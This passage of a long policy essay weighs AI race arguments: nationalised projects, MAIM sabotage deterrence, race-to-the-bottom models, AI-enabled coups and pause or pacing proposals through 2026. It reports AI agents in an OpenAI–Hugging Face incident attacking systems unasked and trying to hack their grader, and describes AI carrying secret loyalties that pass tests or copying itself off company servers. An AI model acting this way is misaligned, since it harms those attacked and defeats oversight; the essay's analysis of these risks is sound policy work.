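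It would also hold for a long American pause that China ignored. Copying would delay the loss of the lead by only a couple of months, because the rival would first have six months of finished work to copy. A short pause is less risky, but a company with a six-month lead that stopped for nine months should expect to end up behind unless it had an exceptional reason to think otherwise.

The objection that slowing down would help China would hold even for a modest slowdown if a lead of a few months let one country permanently disable its rival. No amount of spare compute would then help the loser. China would have the same reason to fear an American lead, so each side would have an incentive to take risks it would otherwise refuse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used a similar scenario in 2024 to argue that the American government would have to take charge of developing advanced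 AI.

Even then, the harm of losing the lead has to be weighed against the danger of going too fast. To use made-up numbers, if slowing down cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 20% to 15% but raised the chance that China gets there first from 10% to 20%, it would be worthwhile only if a Chinese lead were less than half as bad as the catastrophe. Someone who thinks the catastrophe could kill everyone, and expects a Chinese lead to mean an unpleasant rivalry between two nuclear powers, should favor slowing down, while someone who expects a permanent worldwide dictatorship might well oppose it.

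## Does racing make a military takeover more likely?

Leopold Aschenbrenner wants America to win the race to superintelligence, and he expects the government to end up running the American effort. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the US government would have some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge into it more or less voluntarily, Congress would approve trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Page feared something close to this, but Aschenbrenner thinks it is necessary, mostly because of the race with China.

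Safety-focused writers have used that reasoning against accelerationists. They argue that if AI decides the balance of power between countries, a race to build it gives the state at least as good a reason to intervene as any warning about AI escaping human control.

### The government's project

Aschenbrenner's main reason for a government project is espionage. He doubts that any private company could keep Chinese intelligence from stealing a model's weights, and a stolen superintelligence would be as useful to China as one built there. Proper security would mean vetting researchers, monitoring them constantly and limiting their freedom to leave, all of which would need intelligence agencies' help. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure a national project, judges that Chinese spies have almost certainly already penetrated every leading American AI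 company.

He also thinks no chief executive should control a weapon like this, because it might let them overthrow the government. He expects regulation to be too slow once AI systems take over AI research. He imagines officials who have ambiguous safety results and want to delay the next training run by three months, just as they hear that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Somebody would have to decide within days, and he would rather it were a government with a clear chain of command than several competing companies.

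Like Ben Thompson, Aschenbrenner says his main claim describes what states will do. He compares this to the 2020 pandemic, when American officials ignored the danger for weeks, then shut down the country and spent more than a tenth of GDP. But he also calls the project the only sane option, so he is recommending it too.

Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, points out that the plan is at odds with Aschenbrenner's professed faith in private enterprise, and calls it the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history. That is slightly overstated, since Aschenbrenner would accept a joint venture in which AI companies deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. But the difference hardly affects Page's worry, because the security state would control the most advanced AI whoever owned the companies.

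In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made a similar proposal. MeriTalk reported that the first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as humans at all mental work. The commission wanted the Pentagon to give the project national priority under the system for rating defence orders. That system is based on the Defense Production Act, the law Pete Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who was also advising Palantir's chief executive, defended the idea by saying that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change often shift the balance of power.

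Helberg's reason was rivalry, and Google's executives gave the same reason a few months later for dropping their pledge on weapons. Neither Helberg nor the executives cited the risk of AI escaping human control as a reason for the military to have it.

Still, Aschenbrenner expected Washington to act only after a frightening demonstration, such as AI that could hack critical systems by itself. Mythos came close to that in 2026 and changed officials' minds, but they responded with early testing and outside audits. At the end of the year the leading companies were still separate private businesses, though his deadline hasn't passed yet.

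### Can AI be decisive and stay private?

Most accelerationists who invoke China want AI to stay in private hands. In one essay, Marc Andreessen argued that companies should build AI as fast as they could, but he also called on governments to work with them to make Western AI dominant. Keeping the government in a supporting role is hard if a lead of a few months could decide which country dominates the world.

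The problem is worse if Parrack's rule of thumb is right that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. Merging four equal American companies would then double the speed of the leading project without any new chips. The real gain would be smaller, because rival companies try different ideas and a merged one might not. But a president who agreed with Chris Brose that a lost lead is never recoverable would find it very hard to resist merging them.

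Accelerationists could answer that competition produces the lead. This fits the e/acc founders' argument that many firms trying different things will beat a planner. The answer works as long as several companies stay roughly level, but Aschenbrenner expected the cost of computing to leave only two or three leaders. Every extra company also gives foreign spies another way in.

Releasing open models, whose weights anyone can download, is a more radical way to stop an army from monopolising advanced AI. Andreessen wanted open models to spread freely for much the same reason. Aschenbrenner objects that China would then get America's superintelligence for free and could build more computers to run it on, and that every rogue state and terrorist group would get a copy too. He would be happy for companies to release models a couple of years behind the best.

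The part of his argument about building more computers looks weak for now because China is short of chips. But his main point is sound, because nobody can keep a lead in AI models while giving those models away. Anyone who wants the best models to be open has to drop the race argument, or at least accept that America's advantage will come from its chips and its ability to use AI.

Accelerationists would be more consistent if they denied that AI will be decisive in the way a bomb is. Electricity transformed armies over decades, as countries rebuilt their factories and learned what to do with it, and being a few months late made no difference. If AI develops the same way, the state has little reason to seize the companies. But there is also little reason to treat a few months' delay as a national disaster, so accelerationists who argue this lose the urgency that made the race argument useful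 to them.

The Boeing arrangement keeps the companies private without requiring anyone to give up the race. Boeing built bombers for the government and used what it learned to build the 707 airliner. It can sell civilian jets to anyone it likes, but stealth fighters only to the government. Aschenbrenner adds that private companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one. An AI company under this arrangement could make a lot of money, but the Pentagon would decide who got its best model.

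### How a rival might respond

A race can also draw in foreign armies. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's plan and examine what else follows. They assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this, act rationally and care most about their own survival.

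Nuclear powers avoid war with one another largely because each could retaliate after an attack. If superintelligence could find and disable a country's missiles, that protection would disappear. China or Russia would have a reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the United States built it, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional missiles to try to keep the war small. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

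America could avoid this risk if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing. It could try to hide the project, but that would be difficult with data centres that use as much power as a city. Its rivals might also hold off attacking if they expected to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety. Keeping spies out would stop a rival from keeping up by stealing, but it would also give that rival more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

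A government that expected such an attack would put soldiers around its data centres, as Aschenbrenner says it must, and would want to know what was happening inside them. So the race would tend to militarise AI even if no American general had wanted to run an AI company.

Katzke and Futerman see two further dangers. The first is that a superintelligence able to defeat every army would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. They think loss of control is more likely in the scenario racers expect, because only a sudden leap in ability would give one country a decisive advantage before others could respond, and a sudden leap would leave no time to develop new methods of control. The second is that if the makers did keep control, the few people in charge would have as great an advantage over their own country as over China.

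They conclude that countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back as long as the other does too. Their illustrative payoffs to one country are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is more than 1/9, so the country doesn't need to trust its rival very much.

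This result depends heavily on the 2, the value of racing alone and winning. If that were 9, the country would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back before doing the same. If it were 11, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who expects superintelligence to be easy to control, and trusts America to use it well, will choose a number above 10 and won't be persuaded by this argument. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use their own mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

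Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational government races despite a risk to all of humanity. The government thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the government doesn't. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it goes ahead. An agreement would change its decision only if it cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

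They are optimistic about verifying compliance with such an agreement because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That expectation was doubtful in 2024 and is more doubtful now. The companies closest to superintelligence are commercial, and they develop their best models on much the same chips and in much the same data centres that they use to serve customers.

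### An arms race or a suicide race?

Max Tegmark, whose book recorded Page's complaint, made a blunter case in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), which attacks the "entente" strategy. Under that strategy, a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly, deny its rivals chips, use AI for what Dario Amodei called "robust military superiority", and offer to share the benefits with countries that supported it. Tegmark replies that the race to AGI is a "suicide race", which both sides lose if either one finishes, and not an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser. He calls it that because he thinks people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

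If he is right about control, this fully answers the race argument, but it doesn't if there is a fair chance of controlling AGI. One of his readers said the real disagreement was about how the risk of losing control compares with the risk of permanent authoritarian rule. The reader guessed that Amodei put the first at 5–25% and the second, if nobody intervened, at 50–75%. Whether or not Amodei holds those estimates, someone who did might reasonably want to race. Another reader objected that the two sides needed an agreement, since one side's refusal to race doesn't stop the other.

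The entente strategy also complicates the story of Anthropic and the Pentagon. Well before he refused to drop Anthropic's two limits on military use, Amodei argued that democracies should use AI to gain military superiority. These positions are compatible, because someone can want a strong army without wanting it to have every possible weapon. But a plan that depends on armies gives them grounds to demand a say in how it works, and most generals will find a promise of military superiority more appealing than a warning about alignment.

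### Threatening each other's data centres

Katzke and Futerman treat an attack on an AI project as a danger, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using the threat of such an attack to prevent a race, an idea it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, Page's predecessor as Google's chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

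Under MAIM, each country watches the other's most advanced AI projects. If one seems about to let AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves, the other sabotages the project, starting with covert interference in training runs and going as far as physical attacks on data centres if milder measures fail. Because both countries know this, neither races to build superintelligence. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, but MAIM would stop a project before it was finished, rather than threaten retaliation after an attack as nuclear deterrence does. The plan also includes regular communication, inspections, and placing data centres in remote areas so that an attack wouldn't kill civilians.

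Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would stop anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a country which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* argues that the red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and that sabotage might not delay a rival for long. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that either country could gain a decisive advantage when one's AI is probably only months ahead of the other's.

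The hardest problem may be seeing what the other side is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service. American officials might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence and attack. They might also miss a real rush if it came from a better algorithm, as they missed the Chinese company DeepSeek's progress before January 2025. Each side also has a reason to attack first if it fears that the other is about to.

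In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that many of these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They also say that deterrence can be useful without stopping a rival completely, because a country that fears sabotage has to spend money on protection and may avoid the riskiest methods. Red lines don't have to be exact, either. America has never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid.

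The reply on red lines is fairly good, but it doesn't solve the problem of seeing what a rival is doing. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on inspections that could grow out of deterrence, yet deterrence needs good information from the start, when neither side trusts the other enough to provide it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects deterrence to slow AI but not stop it permanently, and warns that if companies learned to resist cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

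MAIM would do little to keep the military out of AI. Each country's armed forces and intelligence agencies would have to spy on foreign projects, protect domestic ones and judge which experiments might provoke a rival. AI companies would need the security services' approval for much of their research. This might still be much better than a war or an uncontrolled race, but Page would have disliked the military's role.

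Researchers at RAND have proposed a less threatening approach. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making America resilient enough to cope if someone else gets AGI first. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also recommends resilience, along with mutual restraint, instead of threats of preventive war. A country confident that it could survive coming second would have less reason to race or to take over its own companies. But resilience would not help if whoever gets AGI first can defeat everyone else in a single move.

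### Trading safety for speed

Critics of MAIM worry that rivals will know too little about each other, but in an earlier model of an AI race, knowing more usually makes things worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams that are each trying to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if enmity is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1.

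Suppose two teams with *µ* = 1 and enmity 1 both start with a safety level of 0.6, and neither knows how capable either team is. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.6 to it, so it gains about 0.006. But it was already going to win half the time, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams cut their precautions. At a safety level of 0.4, the gain would be only 0.004, and each team would do better to add precautions. They settle at 0.5, where the gain and loss are equal, and the winner causes a disaster half the time.

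For two teams and *µ* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

Information about capabilities raises the risk because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that learns it is weak will take more chances. When everyone's capability is known, the stronger team takes only as much care as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. With the same lead and enmity of 0.5, it can choose a level of 0.6 because its rival is less desperate to catch up.

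Armstrong and his co-authors suggest encouraging teams to merge, because fewer teams usually means less danger, and they list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity. But a merger like Aschenbrenner's could raise enmity between countries. By the paper's formulas, five companies that know one another's capabilities and have an enmity of 0.5 face a 67% chance of disaster. Merging them into two projects cuts this to 42% if the enmity stays the same. If the two projects belong to hostile governments and enmity rises to 1, the chance goes back up to 67%.

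These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. They assume *µ* = 1, meaning the weakest possible team could match the strongest by taking no precautions while the strongest took them all. If *µ* is 2, so that capability matters more, the risks at enmity 1 fall to 0%, 33% and 42%. Armstrong and colleagues also note that they gave every team the same enmity, left out fuzzy information, and went straight to the final balance without modelling how the race unfolded.

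The model also leaves out governments that might regulate or seize a team, spies who might copy the leader's work, and the option of building the system first and pausing before using it. It assumes that safety always slows a team down, whereas careless companies sometimes lose time through accidents. The model still supports the modest conclusion that people who see a rival's victory as a catastrophe will accept a greater risk of causing a catastrophe themselves. The race argument encourages people to see a Chinese victory that way.

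### Coups carried out with AI

Even a country that won the race safely would have to worry about who controlled the resulting AI. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power over a country. A military takeover of AI could make such a coup easier.

People who stage a coup normally need a lot of help. Soldiers have to follow their orders, officials have to keep the state running, and any of them can refuse. Davidson and his co-authors identify three conditions under which AI could remove this obstacle:

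- Leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Someone who builds AI systems gives them a secret loyalty, which passes every test and shows itself only after the government has come to depend on them.
- A few people have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons.

In a 2025 interview with Davidson, Wiblin discusses how such a group might proceed. It could subvert the existing armed forces, or a private group could build its own AI-controlled force. An elected leader could also use AI to gradually dismantle the checks on his power. Only some of these routes involve generals, and Aschenbrenner is right that a company's chief executive could be as dangerous as a president.

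He would rely on the institutions that have restrained the American government for two centuries. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's leaders, and he lists generals' refusal to follow illegal orders among the safeguards. But he also expects the project to replace almost the whole American arsenal within a few years, largely with AI systems. If those systems obeyed whoever was in charge, the safeguard of refusal would be gone. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, and they doubt that anyone could work out how to achieve this during a secret race.

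Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, considers a merger more generally. A single project would give spies fewer targets and end the race between Western companies. It might also reduce racing with China if it widened America's lead enough, or it might frighten China into going faster. Hadshar and Davidson think centralising is probably bad on balance because it concentrates power, but they are very unsure.

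Speed matters mainly through the third condition. Suppose two companies are three months apart when AI systems take over the research and make it ten times as fast. If the gap stays at three months, it amounts to two and a half years of progress at the old rate. The leader might have capabilities that nobody else could match or even recognise. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, how much the first AGI project can decide what happens next depends on how fast, large and concentrated this surge of progress is. So a fast enough race could end in a monopoly even if it began with many competitors, which is a problem for accelerationists who rely on competition to keep power spread out.

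Centralisation probably still matters more than speed. A president whose army consisted entirely of loyal machines could stage a coup even if AI had taken thirty years to develop. Fast progress that reached several independent groups at about the same time would be frightening, but each group could use its own AI to watch the others, and a plotter would have to overcome all of them. Speed is dangerous mainly because it concentrates power and leaves courts and legislatures too little time to react.

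On this point accelerationists have a better case than Aschenbrenner, because several companies under different owners protect against a takeover as long as their capabilities stay close. Davidson and his co-authors want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier for the same reason. They also want outside experts to check models for secret loyalties, and they want rules that stop AI systems from helping anyone seize power, including the people who run the project. A government in a hurry to beat China would be tempted to skip the checks, and it could use secrecy as an excuse to keep the experts out.

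## Can AI be slowed without giving governments too much power?

A government might abuse the power to slow AI down, just as it might abuse AI that it raced to build. Companies can ignore a slowdown that nobody enforces, so somebody would have to inspect their data centres and be able to stop work there. Some accelerationists think anyone strong enough to do that would be more dangerous than the AI.

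### From fear of catastrophe to a world state

Peter Thiel has made the most dramatic case that slowing AI would give governments too much power. In a 2025 interview, he told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that the Antichrist would take over the world by talking constantly about Armageddon. He argued that people frightened of nuclear war, pandemics or AI would accept a single world government that promised them peace and safety.

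The argument against a world state also works without the theology. Most dictators have foreign enemies, and some of their subjects manage to leave. A world state would have no foreign enemies and its subjects would have nowhere to go, so a tyrant who captured it might never lose power. Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk also covers this outcome, because humanity would permanently lose most of its potential.

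Critics such as Thiel often cite Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) to show where such fears lead. Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been good or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. For example, if anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials, and only one person in a million wanted to blow up a city, about 8,000 people would have both the means and the desire to do it. Bostrom hypothesises that continued progress will eventually produce a black ball, which will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless governments become far better at stopping individuals before they act and at cooperating with each other.

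Bostrom then imagines a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to anything suspicious. He estimates that this would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He doesn't recommend the system, and he discusses the danger that a despot would use it.

Enforcing a slowdown would require monitoring private homes only if people could build a dangerous AI system there. At present, building one takes data centres so large that Epoch AI can study them from satellite images, so inspectors could monitor those sites instead. Enforcement would get harder as training got cheaper. If the cost of training a given model fell tenfold every year, one that costs $1 billion today would cost $10,000 in five years, and a government that still wanted to prevent it would have to monitor a great many private computers. A slowdown of a year or two therefore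 needs much less policing than a permanent ban.

Arms inspections haven't led to world government either. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year, and neither country became any less independent. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. Agreements like these have tended to fail because they were too weak. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to slow AI, but a different one from the world government Thiel describes.

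Thiel also co-founded Palantir, and Douthat suggested to him that the Antichrist might find its software rather useful.

### Who decides what is catastrophic?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Richard Sutton about succession, has a more practical worry, that governments could abuse AI regulation. AI-risk advocates want regulators to act against things like "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk", but Patel thinks these terms are so vague that they would hand a future despot "a fully loaded bazooka". He made this argument in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (March 2026), after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

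If a model tells users that the government's tariffs are a mistake, Patel argues, officials could call it manipulative and ban it. If it won't help with mass surveillance, they could call it a threat to national security. If it refuses an order because it has its own sense of right and wrong, they could call that an autonomy risk. The Pentagon had just threatened Anthropic with two laws that had nothing to do with AI. Patel argues that officials who could stretch those laws so far would do much worse with one written for AI.

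He would instead ban specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws limiting what the government itself may do with AI. He says countries handled the Industrial Revolution this way, restricting chemical weapons without giving the state control of every factory.

Banning harmful uses works best when a person is directing the AI. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, in what became known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face runs a popular site for sharing AI models). A law against cyberattacks can't deter software. It could punish the developer, but a developer who is liable for whatever its model does has to test the model before running it, and the law then needs a standard for judging whether the tests were good enough. That brings back much of the regulation Patel wanted to avoid.

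His examples also show that a government can bully an AI company without any AI law. A well-drafted law might protect companies by defining exactly when officials may act. But it would also have to limit officials' existing powers, or it would just give them another way to bully companies.

A state doesn't need a safety regulator to carry out mass surveillance. Patel estimates that for about $30 billion a year, AI could already process an image from each of America's 100 million security cameras every ten seconds, and he expects the price to fall tenfold each year. If those figures are right, leaving AI alone would also greatly increase the state's power.

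Safety measures take money and time, so a company that adopts them alone falls behind. Patel grants that coordination could reduce the risk, but he admits he doesn't know how to design a regulator that wouldn't tempt a government to take control of everything.

Amodei tried to answer this sort of objection three months later in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Under his proposal, the government could block a model only for unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds up the other three. Outside testers would assess those risks, and the law would include protections against political favouritism.

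This is much narrower than "catastrophic risk", but "loss of control" is close to the term Patel feared most. Congress could define "loss of control" by behavior that can be tested, such as a model copying itself off the company's computers or disabling the software that monitors it. A model that only refused to help an official would then pass.

### The pause that nobody took

The argument over slowing AI became public in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark's organisation, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and Stuart Russell. If the companies wouldn't agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They said the pause should be verifiable but didn't explain how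 to verify it. No company paused, and by July Musk had announced a new AI company.

Katja Grace had made a more careful case three months before the letter, in her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She was puzzled that people who thought AI might kill everyone spent so little time considering whether to build it more slowly. Many of them assumed that nobody can hold back a profitable technology. Grace replied that people hold back such technologies all the time, and gave human cloning and geoengineering as examples. She also questioned whether countries were in an arms race, for much the same reason Tegmark later called it a suicide race.

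Her examples show restraint is possible, though most of them are easier cases than AI. Hardly anyone would make a fortune from cloning humans, and a country that doesn't clone people has no reason to fear one that does. Nuclear power, another of her examples, is more like AI because it is worth a lot of money. But the countries that gave it up didn't think their neighbours could use reactors to dominate the world.

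The best-known reply to the pause movement came that September from Nora Belrose, a researcher at the nonprofit AI laboratory EleutherAI. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, she argued that a pause would make catastrophe more likely in three ways. Safety researchers would have to test their ideas on old models, making their work less useful. Chipmakers would keep producing chips, and when the pause ended developers could use all of them at once to make a sudden leap. And research would continue in secret or move to countries with looser rules.

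Supporters of a pause had fairly good answers to the second objection. Companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train better models, and a government could raise the limit gradually instead of removing it overnight. The third objection was a good argument against a pause in one country, but the letter had asked for a pause that included every major developer.

Amodei (2026), surprisingly, agrees with Belrose about safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known how to use the time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, he says, and studying their alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn so much from today's models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This agrees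 with Bostrom's advice to build the dangerous system quickly and pause before launching it.

Amodei somewhat understates what people could have done in 2023. Governments could have hired inspectors, companies could have improved their security, and both could have agreed on tests while there was less at stake. None of this required stronger models. Instead, they had to begin in 2026, when AI was already doing part of the research that made it more powerful. Belrose opposed a pause in the hope of avoiding a sudden acceleration, but that acceleration may be happening even though there was no pause.

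Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, argued that a pause could become indefinite as regulations piled up, and that enforcing it worldwide might require something like a world government. Scott Alexander described a more modest option, a "surgical" pause. The leading companies would stop just before they built something dangerous and use their lead to work on safety, rather than stopping for a fixed period in 2023. This would be difficult because somebody would have to recognise the right moment and persuade everyone to stop when they had the most to gain from continuing.

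### Racing companies ask for a speed limit

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. About a week later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) set out draft rules for doing this in America. It was published on the blog of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress.

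Amodei joined them on 12 September, giving two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the Hugging Face incident had alarmed him. OpenAI's agents had acted like a fanatical collective, sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

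His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and companies would agree on limits, and the United States would try to coordinate with China. Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed him within hours, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, did not back him.

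There were less noble reasons to join in. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, and was by then winning the race it wanted to slow. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the competitors write the rules.

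Two days after Amodei's essay, David Sacks answered that AI companies didn't need Washington's permission to slow down, a reply Bolt (2026) reported with approval in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he soon went further, suggesting that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had helped set off the alarm, was "orchestrated".

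Sacks was partly right about permission, as the companies have since shown by slowing some of their work without giving any official new power. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. According to Parekh, Anthropic also put off training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 people from capability research to safety and security.

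But one company can give up only so much of its lead. Parekh notes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a lot to give up. The obvious solution is for them all to slow down together, but they may need permission, because competitors who agree to hold back a product can break competition law. Amodei says that some useful coordination is legally difficult without government support. Congress could exempt safety agreements from competition law without letting any official block a model, but it would have to stop the companies from using their meetings to fix prices or keep out newcomers.

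Sacks also answered, Axios reported in December, that Amodei's plan amounted to "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets the government to write rules in its favour. He objected specifically to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ calculations used to train a model. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that the leading models take about 10²⁷ calculations, so rules meant for them would also burden companies that use a hundredth as many.

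A rough calculation supports him. An H100 chip in practice does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $14 million. A fairly small company could raise that much, but might not have much left for lawyers and auditors. Raising the threshold would fix this. Some of Amodei's other rules would hurt Anthropic more than any newcomer, since only a company with a frontier model would have to wait before using it. That makes regulatory capture a less likely motive for proposing them.

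### Who would hold the brake?

Five proposals divide power very differently. The 2023 letter left most power with the companies. In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin proposed a shared switch for AI chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty that November. Amodei published his plan for legislation on 30 November 2026, and Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* within hours.

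| Proposal | Who decides | What they measure | How they catch cheats | When a limit lifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Companies, or governments if they refuse | Whether a model is stronger than GPT-4 | Not specified | After at least six months |
| MIRI's treaty | A coalition led by America and China | Computing used in training, and some research | Chip tracking, inspections, intelligence | When members can build superintelligence safely |
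| Buterin's switch | International bodies that must all agree | Whether large AI chips are running | Chips stop without fresh signatures | After a year or two |
| Amodei's plan | A government agency | Capabilities, safeguards and days since training | Evaluators inside companies | After 60–90 days, or when safeguards catch up |
| OpenAI's limits | Companies | Perplexity and other tests | No outside enforcer | When a company shows that its safeguards are good enough |

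MIRI's proposed treaty is the strictest. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of what leading models use, and require monitoring of runs above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so people could keep smaller clusters with little risk that one would break the ban. A cluster of 16 costs around half a million dollars, so inspectors would deal with universities and medium-sized companies, but not with people who own a laptop.

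The ban on research is more troubling. Better methods can do the same work with less computing, so the treaty would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide. To enforce this, inspectors would have to find out what researchers were thinking about and decide which ideas were dangerous, which is much closer to what Thiel fears than counting chips is. Yudkowsky had already written in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Any treaty has to threaten countries that break it, but it is hard to describe inspections backed by airstrikes as light.

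Buterin's "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, would instead speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines, better air filters and software that is harder to hack. These need no world authority, because nobody has to decide who deserves protection. In case they aren't enough, he suggests building a way to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. To keep running, every large AI chip would need new signatures each week from several international bodies, at least one without military ties, and the signatures would authorize either all the chips or none.

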